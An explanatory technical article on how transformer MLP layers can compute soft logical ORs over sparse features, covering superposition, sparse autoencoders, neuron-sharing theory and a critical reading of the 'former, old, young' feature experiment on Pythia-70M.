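# How transformer layers compute a logical OR over sparse features

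## What does it mean for a layer to compute an OR of features?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector, which a stack of layers revises. Researchers who study the network's internal workings describe these vectors in terms of features. A feature is a direction in the vector space that stands for some property of the text. Its strength at a token, called its activation, is zero most of the time. Some features after a layer respond to any one of several features before it, and the layer then behaves as if it computed a logical OR.

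In one small language model, the words "former", "old" and "young" each have their own feature before a certain layer, and after that layer a single feature is active on all three. Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman (2023) reported this case in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs* and called it a "weighted logical OR". Such a feature might be useful because many of the same nouns follow all three words, but that is a guess and not part of the finding. The significance of the finding depends on what "compute" means here, which takes some background on the layer to explain.

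### The residual stream and the MLP

The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the vector the model initially looks up for the token and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

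A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. An OR inside an MLP can therefore only combine features that are present at the same token. If the relevant words are at different positions, attention has to move the information to the same position first.

At one position, with residual stream $x$, the MLP does the following:

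$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the stream into one number per neuron, and typically there are four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each number then goes through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The simplest is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero; many language models use a smoothed relative of it, the GELU. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the width of the stream. (A rescaling step, layer normalisation, comes before all this. Analysts usually fold most of it into the weights.)

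The nonlinear function makes an exact OR possible. An OR outputs 1 when feature A, feature B, or both are present, but in a purely linear layer, if each feature alone produced 1, the two together would have to produce 2.

### More features than neurons

Most neurons in language models have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We therefore talk about features rather than neurons, although neurons would be simpler and early work tried to use them.

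The leading explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that networks exploit this room and pay for it in interference. Suppose the stream is a sum of features, $x = \sum_j f_j d_j$, where $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$ its direction, with length 1. Reading along the direction of feature $i$ then gives

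$$d_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The first term is the signal, and the second is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $d_i$. The interference stays manageable because features are sparse, meaning that nearly all the $f_j$ are zero at any given token. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data.

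Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed the effect of sparsity in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were almost always on, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

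*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two on-or-off features. Applying a ReLU to $h$ recovers $f_1$, and applying one to $-h$ recovers $f_2$. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel. If each is on independently at 1% of tokens, that happens once in 10,000 tokens, and the ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance in each feature. A linear readout of $h$ recovers at most half, however sparse the features are.

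This gap between linear and nonlinear reading matters for the OR because an MLP's first matrix reads linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough for a linear reader to recover $m$ features when at most $k$ are active at once, and that nearly this much is necessary. With an unrestricted decoder, order $k \log(m/k)$ would be enough, so linear reading needs roughly $k$ times more width. In both cases the required width grows only logarithmically with $m$, which leaves room for far more features than dimensions.

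### How researchers find the features

The directions do not come labelled. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary,

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

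and the decoder adds up the feature directions, each scaled by its activation, to rebuild the original vector:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises a loss with two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty on the total activation (an L1 penalty), with a constant $\lambda$ to set the balance:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty keeps only a few features active at a time. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct every vector very well by spreading it over thousands of features, but nobody could interpret the result. Because the penalty grows with activation strength, it also tends to make the SAE's activations too low, which matters when an argument depends on how strongly one feature fires compared with another.

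Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

To study an OR across an MLP, a researcher needs one dictionary of input features, for the residual stream before the MLP, and another of output features, for the MLP's output. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that researchers typically train each layer's SAE separately. Because this training doesn't link features across the two dictionaries, researchers have to establish any links afterwards.

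Researchers train a transcoder, by contrast, to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, again through a small number of active features, so that its features represent steps of the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how a transcoder can replace the MLP layers and make the model easier to interpret.

In an ablation, a researcher removes a feature's activation or replaces it with another value as the model runs, then measures what changes downstream. Bricken and colleagues ran a text through the model as far as the MLP, set their Arabic-script feature to zero at every token, and then ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

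### From the Boolean OR to the soft OR

In Boolean logic, A OR B is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) builds an OR gate in a toy transformer, where A and B are the two components that feed the gate. It also builds an AND gate and an "adder" that sums two inputs of unequal size.

| A | B | A OR B | A AND B | Adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
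| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| off | on | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

For two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and add up to $s$, the OR gate is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$ and the AND gate is $\text{ReLU}(s - 1)$. The same OR formula works for more inputs. With three inputs, the truth table has eight rows, and the OR is 1 in seven of them.

Features in a language model vary in strength from token to token instead of taking only the values 0 and 1. A soft OR over them is a graded response that is high when at least one feature is active and low when none is. One feature may raise the output more than another, as B does in the adder column.

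To turn graded numbers into a truth table, we have to choose a threshold at which the output counts as on, and that choice can change the truth table. The same numbers in the adder column give an OR with a threshold of 0.5, a copy of B at 1.25, and an AND at 2.

Zero is a doubtful threshold for an SAE feature in practice, although it seems natural because the encoder's ReLU makes most activations exactly zero. When Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation was above 5. Counting every activation above zero would therefore include many that have nothing to do with the feature's apparent meaning.

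Without a threshold, the OR and the adder differ most in the last row of the table, where both inputs are present and the OR gives 1 while the adder gives 2.5. Some inputs are exclusive, meaning that they almost never fire at the same token. For example, a single token cannot be both "former" and "old", so the features for those words are exclusive if they fire only on the words themselves. For such inputs, ordinary text gives almost no evidence of what the output would be if both were present.

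### Pattern, structure and cause

The statement that a layer computes an OR of features can be a claim about data, structure or cause. The data claim is that, across a large body of text, the output feature is active wherever at least one of the input features is. The structural claim is that the model's weights connect each input to the output. The causal claim is that changing an input changes the output. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

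The pattern is the easiest to check because it only takes counting, but it can appear even if the layer doesn't compute an OR. Balcells and colleagues note that two correlated features could in principle fire through unrelated mechanisms. The output feature might respond to "old" because of some part of the residual stream that the first dictionary didn't capture, while the input feature for "old" has no effect on it. They think it more plausible that the earlier feature drives the later one, and their ablations give that view some support, but they present their links as correlations.

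Claims about structure are based on the weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues define a virtual weight between two layers as the product of one layer's output weights and the other's input weights, which measures how strongly the later layer reads the earlier layer's output. The idea can be extended to a pair of features. Across an MLP, however, the activation function comes in the middle of the product, so the strength of the connection depends on what else is active at that token.

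Connections between features also vary in strength. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* reports that a typical SAE feature is slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier features, and that these weak links can add up to a large total effect. So if a feature is listed as having three inputs, those are usually only its three strongest. A large weight can also overstate a feature's role. Bricken and colleagues warn that a feature with a large weight to a predicted word may be active only where other features outweigh it.

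Showing that one feature causes another requires an intervention. Balcells and colleagues ask how much the later feature would change on average, over all tokens on which both features fire, if the earlier one were set to zero and everything else stayed the same. For an OR, the answer depends heavily on which tokens go into that average. If A is the only active input feature, removing it switches the output off, but if B is also active, the output stays on even though A is one of its causes.

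Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, starting with whether a decoder can detect the feature. The fifth level, causal use, requires an intervention such as ablation. At the sixth, an explanation must also predict the results of interventions that weren't used to construct it. The claim that a layer computes an OR of A and B can be tested at this level because it predicts that removing A while B remains won't change the output, but removing both will make it collapse.

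## When does a weighted sum behave like an OR?

The smallest part of an MLP that can act as a logic gate is a single neuron that reads two input features. If the features have strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the neuron computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 - b)$$

Here $b$ is a threshold (the neuron's bias with its sign reversed). Suppose that both weights are positive and that $b$ is zero or more. The output is then above zero exactly when the weighted sum exceeds $b$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the strengths that the features have when they are active, the neuron is

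- an OR if $w_1 x_1 > b$ and $w_2 x_2 > b$, so that either feature is enough alone;
- an AND if neither product exceeds $b$ but $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ does.

In another case, only one feature, say the first, exceeds the threshold on its own. The output is then on whenever that feature is on, and the other feature can only make the output larger.

More generally, if $n$ inputs all have weight 1 and strength 1, a neuron with a threshold between $t-1$ and $t$ fires when at least $t$ of them are active. For three inputs, a threshold of 0.5 gives an OR, 1.5 gives a majority vote, and 2.5 gives an AND.

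### One set of weights, two gates

The conditions depend on the products of weights and strengths, so the weights alone don't determine which gate the neuron computes. For example, if both features have strength 3 when active, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(2.1 f_1 + 1.5 f_2 - 4)$ behaves like an OR, because either feature alone makes its output positive. If both have strength 1.5, the same neuron behaves like an AND, because its output is positive only when both are active.

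| Active features | Output at strength 3 | Output at strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ only | 6.3 − 4 = 2.3 | 0 (3.15 is below 4) |
| $f_2$ only | 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 | 0 (2.25 is below 4) |
| both | 10.8 − 4 = 6.8 | 5.4 − 4 = 1.4 |

If the two features have equal strength whenever they are active, the neuron never fires at strengths up to 1.11. From 1.11 to 1.90 it computes an AND, from 1.90 to 2.67 it fires exactly when $f_1$ is active, and above 2.67 it computes an OR. If $f_1$ instead has strength 1.5 and $f_2$ has strength 3, the neuron fires exactly when $f_2$ is active, even though $f_2$ has the smaller weight.

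Which logic gate a neuron implements depends on how strongly its inputs fire as well as how they connect to it. These strengths vary from token to token, so the same neuron can act as an OR in one sentence and an AND in another.

An OR tolerates this variation better than an AND does. Suppose both weights equal $w$ and an active feature can have any strength between $a$ and $M$. The neuron always computes an OR if its threshold $b$ is below $wa$. It always computes an AND only if the strongest single input doesn't exceed the threshold and the weakest pair does, so $wM \le b < 2wa$. No threshold satisfies this if the strongest activation is at least twice the weakest.

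### Capping the sum

With a threshold of zero and non-negative inputs, the neuron computes a weighted sum, which overshoots when both features are on. Raising the threshold increases the relative overshoot. If both inputs have strength 1 and weight 1, then at a threshold of 0.5 the output is 0.5 when one feature is on and 1.5 when both are, so turning on the second feature triples the output, whereas it would double it at a threshold of zero.

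A second neuron can fix this. For non-negative inputs,

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$$

With $s = x_1 + x_2$, an MLP can compute OR as $\text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$, using two neurons that read the same sum with different biases and have output weights of +1 and −1. If $s$ is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is zero and the result is $s$. If $s$ is larger, the result is $s - (s - 1) = 1$. The one-neuron OR gate $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$ gives the same values as long as $s$ isn't negative. If interference pushes $s$ below zero, the one-neuron gate's output becomes negative, while the two-neuron version's output stays at zero.

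For inputs that are either 0 or 1, the neuron that does the subtracting is an AND gate. The capped sum is therefore an instance of a general identity:

$$x_1 \vee x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 \wedge x_2)$$

The symbols $\vee$ and $\wedge$ stand for OR and AND. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, and subtracting their AND corrects it to 1.

The GELU's rounded corner makes the cap inexact, so the two-neuron formula gives about 0.16 with no input on, 0.84 with one and 1.11 with both. Multiplying the input weights and biases by five and dividing the output weights by five brings these values to within a millionth of 0, 1 and 1. A GELU layer can therefore compute a nearly exact OR, but only if the inputs to its neurons are large enough.

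The capped sum is one of several functions that someone might loosely call an OR. Another is the exclusive OR (XOR), which is on when exactly one input is on.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Maximum | Capped sum | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All five functions agree in the first three rows. In the last row, the sum gives 2, the XOR gives 0, and the other three give 1. The maximum and the capped sum can differ on graded inputs. For two inputs of 0.4, the maximum is 0.4 and the capped sum is 0.8.

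### Exclusive and redundant inputs

Whether the last row matters depends on how often both inputs are on. Exclusive inputs are almost never on together, so curve fitting on ordinary text cannot distinguish an OR from a sum or an XOR.

Two rare, independent features are seldom active together, so their sum almost always equals their OR. Suppose each is active at 0.1% of tokens. Both are then active at one token in a million, or about one in 2,000 of the tokens where at least one is active. The sum is wrong only when both are active, so its average error is tiny. A good linear fit to the layer's output is therefore little evidence of whether the layer caps that output when both features are active.

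For mutually exclusive inputs, a linear layer already gives the correct values, so training creates little pressure to cap the sum. The nonlinearity is useful only for removing interference. This probably applies to the "former, old, young" feature.

Redundant inputs fire together, and each of them is enough to activate the output. For example, suppose a feature for the word "Paris" and a feature for French cities are both active on "Paris", and either is enough to activate an output feature for France. Without the cap, the sum would be twice as large on "Paris" as on "Lyon", where only the feature for French cities is active. Once the output has reached the cap, removing one input doesn't change the output, which complicates both ablation and gradient methods.

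If two features almost always fire together, nearly every token has both active or neither, and an AND gives the same output as an OR in those cases. To show that either feature is enough alone, a researcher has to find the rare tokens where only one is active, or switch one off when both are.

### Many ORs in one layer

The discussion so far assumes that the neuron reads its inputs perfectly. In superposition, the directions it reads overlap with those of other features, so the OR's weighted sum includes interference from every input.

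Suppose that the feature directions are random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The overlap between any two of them averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A neuron that reads $n$ inputs with weight 1 adds up their $n$ directions. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, the neuron picks up $n \times k$ of these small overlaps. Their signs are random, so the total grows with the square root of their number:

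$$\text{interference} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n k}{d}}$$

The signal from one active input is 1. With $d = 512$ and $k = 20$, the interference is $\sqrt{60/512} \approx 0.34$ for an OR of three inputs. For an OR of 25 inputs, it is $\sqrt{500/512} \approx 0.99$, almost as large as the signal.

Li, Jiang and colleagues derive the exact distribution for random Gaussian directions in *The Ball and the Box* (2026). If $K$ features are active in total and $j$ of them are among the $n$ equally weighted inputs, the spread is close to $\sqrt{(nK - j^2)/d}$. For three inputs, with one active alongside 20 other features, this gives 0.35, so the rough formula is accurate enough here.

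A threshold helps by discarding small values. The following table gives the chance of a false alarm when no input is active and the chance of a miss when one input is active, assuming the interference is normally distributed.

| Inputs | Interference | False alarms at $b = 0.5$ | Misses at $b = 0.5$ | False alarms at $b = 0.8$ | Misses at $b = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.003% | 16% |
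| 3 | 0.34 | 7% | 8% | 1% | 28% |
| 25 | 0.99 | 31% | 31% | 21% | 42% |

A false-alarm rate of 7% is high for an output that should rarely be on. If three mutually exclusive inputs are each active on 0.1% of tokens, the OR should be on for 0.3% of them, and a threshold of 0.5 would produce about 26 false alarms for every correct activation. A threshold of 0.8 would still produce between four and five. Under these assumptions, a single neuron doesn't compute a clean OR of even three features.

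Errors fall quickly as the inputs get stronger, so an OR can be reliable for strong activations but noisy for weak ones. If the three inputs fire at strength 3 while the 20 other features stay at 1, a threshold of 1.5 reduces false alarms to about six in a million tokens and misses to about six in 100,000 activations.

A negative bias that removes small positive interference also shrinks the real signal, as Shi and colleagues point out. For example, a threshold of 0.5 turns an input of 1 into an output of 0.5, which later weights have to scale up. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a related effect in a trained network that computes a ReLU of each of 100 features, each active 2% of the time. Active features leak into the outputs of inactive ones through shared neurons, and the network reduces all its outputs, which limits the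 resulting error. According to Shi and colleagues, the outputs rise with an average slope of only about 0.81.

The estimate also assumes that the active features are selected at random. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an adversary can coordinate activations so that their small overlaps add up and overwhelm the bias. Li and colleagues show that interference then grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. For ordinary text, the growth rate is probably between these two, because related features tend to occur together and may have overlapping directions.

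Structure can also make an OR easier to compute. Suppose the directions of all $n$ inputs have an overlap of $\rho$ with one shared direction. A neuron that reads only the shared direction receives a signal of $\rho$ from any active input, and its interference is $\sqrt{k/d}$, however many inputs there are. With 25 inputs and $\rho = 0.5$, the signal is about 2.5 times the interference, whereas the two are roughly equal when the input directions are random. "Former", "old" and "young" could plausibly share such a component, since all three are adjectives about time or age. The random estimate is therefore a baseline for unrelated features, and a trained layer may do better.

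### Sharing neurons between gates

A layer that used separate neurons for every gate would soon run out of neurons, since at one neuron per gate, computing all pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features would take 499,500. The theory of computation in superposition concerns how far a network can reduce this number by sharing neurons between gates, and most of its results are about ANDs.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that sharing neurons works if the features are sparse. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two of its features are active. A linear readout detects whether A and B are both active by averaging all the neurons that read both. When they are, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. When A and an unrelated feature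 C are active but B is not, the neurons that read all three also fire, but they are only a small share of the neurons in the average, so the average stays close to zero.

The number of neurons this construction needs for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features $m$ if each feature has its own input coordinate, and roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Both growth rates describe very large $m$. For a million features with separate coordinates, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion, so we can't use the theorem to work out how many gates fit in a layer with a few thousand neurons.

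The result also applies to ORs because $x_1 \vee x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 \wedge x_2)$. If a linear readout can recover both inputs and their AND, each to within an error $\varepsilon$, it can recover the OR to within $3\varepsilon$. In a transformer, the residual stream carries the inputs past the MLP, so the shared neurons only have to supply the AND. If the readout uses the MLP's output alone, the neurons also have to supply the sum $x_1 + x_2$.

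Hänni and colleagues use the same idea to cover small Boolean circuits in general, by writing each circuit's output as a linear combination of ANDs. This becomes expensive for wide ORs. An exact OR of three inputs written this way has seven terms:

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$$

An OR of $n$ inputs has $2^n - 1$ terms, which is over 33 million for $n = 25$, and the errors of the terms can add up. A dedicated capped sum needs two neurons whatever $n$ is. (Logic offers another route, since an OR is the negation of an AND of negations. But "not old" is true at almost every token, and these constructions need features that are rarely on.)

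ORs also have a disadvantage that isn't apparent from the identity. AND neurons work well because they ignore any feature that is active alone, which removes most of the interference. An OR neuron can't do this because it has to detect lone features.

Li and colleagues put a number on the difference, though in a setting where every gate has its own output unit and only the stored vector is in superposition. They ask how wide the vector must be for a layer to compute a gate for every possible group of $r$ features, with all the outputs correct at once. Let $m$ be the number of features and $k$ the number active, and define $\lambda_1 = \sqrt{2 \ln k}$ and $\lambda_0 = \sqrt{2 \ln(m - k)}$. These quantities describe how extreme the interference gets among the active and the inactive features. With the best common threshold, the required width for large $k$ is approximately

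$$d_{\text{OR}} = k\big(\lambda_1 + (2r-1)\lambda_0\big)^2 \qquad d_{\text{AND}} = k\big((2r-1)\lambda_1 + \lambda_0\big)^2$$

Inactive features greatly outnumber active ones, so $\lambda_0$ is the larger quantity, and only the OR formula multiplies it by $2r - 1$. If $m = k^4$, for example, computing all the pairwise ANDs takes a width of about $50\,k \ln k$, and computing all the pairwise ORs takes about $98\,k \ln k$. For groups of three, the widths are about $98\,k \ln k$ and $242\,k \ln k$. As the dictionary grows relative to the number of active features, the ratio of the OR width to the AND width approaches $(2r-1)^2$, which is 9 for pairs and 25 for triples.

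Placing the threshold halfway between off and on, at 0.5, raises the requirement for pairwise ORs from $98\,k \ln k$ to $128\,k \ln k$. The best threshold is somewhat higher, because far more gates should be off than on, and the larger group produces more extreme interference.

Li and colleagues checked the formulas by simulation for four kinds of gate, including the OR of two features, with 1,024 active features. The layer got every output right in at most 3.8% of trials at 90% of the predicted width, and in 83% to 98% of trials at 120%, depending on the gate. Requiring every possible OR at once is extreme, and a real layer would compute only the useful ones.

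Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, give a different result, which limits how many gates any network can compute. They consider an architecture whose parameters can be set to compute any list of $m'$ pairwise gates. Each list is a different function and needs its own parameter setting. There are at least $m'!$ lists, counting different orders, so the parameters must hold on the order of $m' \log m'$ bits. A network with square weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight therefore needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons. The proof relies only on counting functions, so it applies to ORs as well as ANDs.

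A network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2 / \log n$ gates, although it could store exponentially many features. This limit applies to an architecture that has to handle every list. Shi and colleagues note that a network built for just one list could be smaller.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction for ANDs that comes close to the limit. Each gate has an "output channel", a random set of neurons that receives both of the gate's inputs. The inputs add up there, and a bias of −1 leaves only the cases where both are present. An OR could use the same channels with a smaller threshold, but single inputs from overlapping channels would then get through, and the network would need further steps to remove them.

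It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Adler and Shavit report that later work found output channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. Shi and colleagues specify that these networks learned pairwise ANDs. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small model on all pairwise ANDs and found dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights.

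The training objective also matters. When the network with 100 features and 50 neurons was trained on squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the rest. When it was trained on fourth-power error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it used five to seven shared neurons for each feature. All these networks computed ANDs or single-feature ReLUs, so they are only indirect evidence about ORs.

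Finding an OR in a layer's activations doesn't show that training put it there. Hänni and colleagues prove that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough MLP with random weights. Since x OR y = x + y − (x AND y), the readout can also recover the ORs wherever it can recover the inputs.

A linear probe can detect an OR before the MLP layer acts. If $s$ is the sum of two on-or-off features, then $s/2 + 1/4$ is within 1/4 of their OR in all four rows of the truth table, and a cutoff at 1/2 gives the exact answer. A successful linear probe for "old or young" after an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the MLP computed it. The MLP can cap the sum, so that two active features give the same output as one, and it can remove interference. A test of whether it computes an OR has to check for these effects.

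## What did the "former, old, young" experiment show?

The three-word OR comes from an exploratory study that Riggs and colleagues posted in December 2023. SAEs find features by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to reduce its error. Riggs and colleagues tried using gradient descent again to find the connections between features. They described the work as a "go fast & get results" set of experiments with many arbitrary choices, and they asked readers for help with several of those choices.

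The model was Pythia-70M, one of the smallest of the open Pythia language models from the research group EleutherAI. It has six layers and about 70 million parameters. Pythia runs the attention and MLP of each layer in parallel, whereas in many transformers the MLP reads the residual stream after the same layer's attention has added to it. The input features therefore describe the stream as it enters the layer. The output features describe what the MLP adds. The study covered layers 1 to 5, counting from zero, so the OR in "layer 1" is in the model's second layer.

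### Predicting one dictionary from the other

With one SAE before the MLP and another after it, every token of text gives two lists of activations. Call the input list $f$ and the output list $g$. Riggs and colleagues trained four kinds of function to predict $g$ from $f$, and compared their mean squared errors:

- linear, $\hat{g} = Wf$;
- linear with a ReLU, $\hat{g} = \text{ReLU}(Wf)$;
- an MLP, $\hat{g} = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 f)$;
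- an MLP with a final ReLU, $\hat{g} = \text{ReLU}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 f))$.

The MLPs in this list are new networks trained on the features and don't use Pythia's own weights. In every layer, the two linear functions had similar errors, and so did the two MLPs, so a final ReLU made little difference. A hidden layer made a larger difference. The study kept the simpler function from each pair. It also left out bias terms, which didn't reduce the error.

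The linear function has no bias or ReLU, so it has no threshold or cap and can only return a weighted sum. It therefore couldn't be used to distinguish a sum from an OR, even if Pythia's MLP computed an exact OR. The weighted sum represents an OR only when someone interprets it as on or off.

### How many features are linear?

The MLP predicted the output features better than the linear function on average, especially in layers 2 and 5. Riggs and colleagues then asked whether a few features caused most of the gap. For each output feature, they subtracted the MLP's loss from the linear function's loss and divided by the size of the layer's activations. They counted a feature as linear if the result was below 0.001. The MLP's output had a typical length of 13 in layer 4 and 52 in layer 5, which is enough to explain why the raw loss was about 16 times larger in layer 5.

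| Layer | Features counted as linear | Largest gap | Fifth-largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0.1401 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.3370 | 0.1069 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.0456 | 0.0069 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0529 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.5555 | 0.0038 |

Layer 5 has both the largest gap and the highest share of linear features. One feature accounts for most of that gap, since the second-largest gap in the layer is only 0.0116. Layer 1, where the OR was found, has the lowest share of linear features.

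The study calls the cut-off of 0.001 "sort of arbitrary". It suggests adding noise to a layer's activations and choosing the largest error that barely affects the model's predictions, but didn't do this.

A fixed cut-off also makes rare features more likely to count as linear. If the loss is averaged over all tokens, as is usual, a feature that is nearly always zero adds very little to it, however badly the function predicts that feature. For example, suppose an output feature has strength 2.4 at one token in 10,000 and is zero elsewhere. A function that always predicted zero would have a loss of $2.4^2 / 10{,}000 \approx 0.0006$. An MLP's loss could be lower by at most that amount, so the feature would count as linear even if the linear function always predicted zero. Dividing by the layer's size, which was about 4 for the MLP output in layer 1, makes the test even easier to pass.

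The 78% to 99.1% figures are therefore hard to interpret. A better measure would compare the error with the feature's own variance, or use only the tokens where the feature is active. One reader of the post asked how the loss difference was defined, and whether it compared tokens with the feature on and off.

### The features that did not fit

The same measure heavily penalizes small percentage errors on features with very large activations. If a feature has an activation of 50 and the linear function is wrong by 10%, the squared error at that token is 25.

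Many of the worst-fitting features had very high activations. Riggs and colleagues looked at the five features with the largest gaps in each layer. In layers 1 to 4, ten of these twenty features, including four of the five in layer 2, were what they call outlier features, which activate very strongly on the first few tokens of a text and on its first delimiter, such as a full stop or a line break. In layer 5, all five had very high activations, mostly on odd tokens. Riggs and colleagues don't explain why a model has such features.

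They also had unusually many connections in the MLP that the study trained. The worst-fitting feature in layer 4 had 112 incoming weights above 0.1, compared with nine for the median feature. The hidden units at the other end of those weights were hard to interpret. Of 30 examined in layer 3, eight were related to outliers, eight responded to several unrelated things, eleven were almost never active, and only one had a single clear meaning. In layer 1, about 80% had a clear meaning. A further penalty to keep most hidden units at zero left about 25 active at a time but didn't make the units much easier to interpret.

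Riggs and colleagues conclude that the MLP computes most features linearly and that these outliers are the nonlinear ones. The first claim may be right, but the loss gap depends on a feature's strength and frequency as well as its nonlinearity. A rare feature that depended on an AND of two inputs could easily have looked linear.

### The three-word OR

To get connections that a person could read, the study retrained the linear function on only those output features that had passed the cut-off. It added an L1 penalty on the weights, which pushes small weights towards zero:

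$$L = \lVert g - \hat{g} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|$$

Riggs and colleagues tried six values of $\lambda$ between $10^{-7}$ and 100. The best compromise between error and sparsity was near $10^{-3}$, and they chose $8 \times 10^{-4}$ to reduce the error a little. For output feature 30 in layer 1, the result was

$$g_{30} = 0.26\, f_{\text{former}} + 0.23\, f_{\text{old}} + 0.10\, f_{\text{young}}$$

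The labels come from examples of text where each feature was active, and the study shows five examples per feature. Output 30 was active on all three words, but about half as strongly on "young" as on the other two.

If each input has strength 1 when its word appears, the output is 0.26 on "former", 0.23 on "old" and 0.10 on "young". Whether this counts as an OR of all three words depends on the threshold.

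| Output counts as on above | Words that are enough alone | Gate over all eight combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | former, old, young | former OR old OR young |
| 0.15 | former, old | former OR old |
| 0.25 | former | former OR (old AND young) |
| 0.30 | none | at least two of the three |

As the threshold rises, "young" is the first word to stop being enough alone. Its input feature would have to be 2.6 times as strong to produce the same output as "former". At a threshold of 0.25, "old" also stops being enough alone, although the weighted sum for "old" and "young" together would be 0.33, which still exceeds the threshold. At 0.30, the same three weights describe a majority vote, in which the output is on only when at least two of the features are active. On ordinary text, where the words appear one at a time, the output would never be on, so nobody would notice the vote.

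The weights need some caution too, because an L1 penalty shrinks the weights that it doesn't remove. If the inputs are exclusive and no other input matters, the fitted weight for input $i$, as long as it is positive, is

$$w_i = \frac{E[g f_i]}{E[f_i^2]} - \frac{\lambda}{2\,E[f_i^2]}$$

where $E$ is the average over all tokens. The first term is the weight that an ordinary regression would give, and the second is the shrinkage, which is larger for inputs that are weak or rare. Suppose two inputs have the same true weight of 0.26 and each is active at one token in 10,000. If one has strength 10, the penalty reduces its weight to 0.22. If the other has strength 5, its weight falls to 0.10. The real amounts depend on how the study scaled its error, so these numbers are only an illustration.

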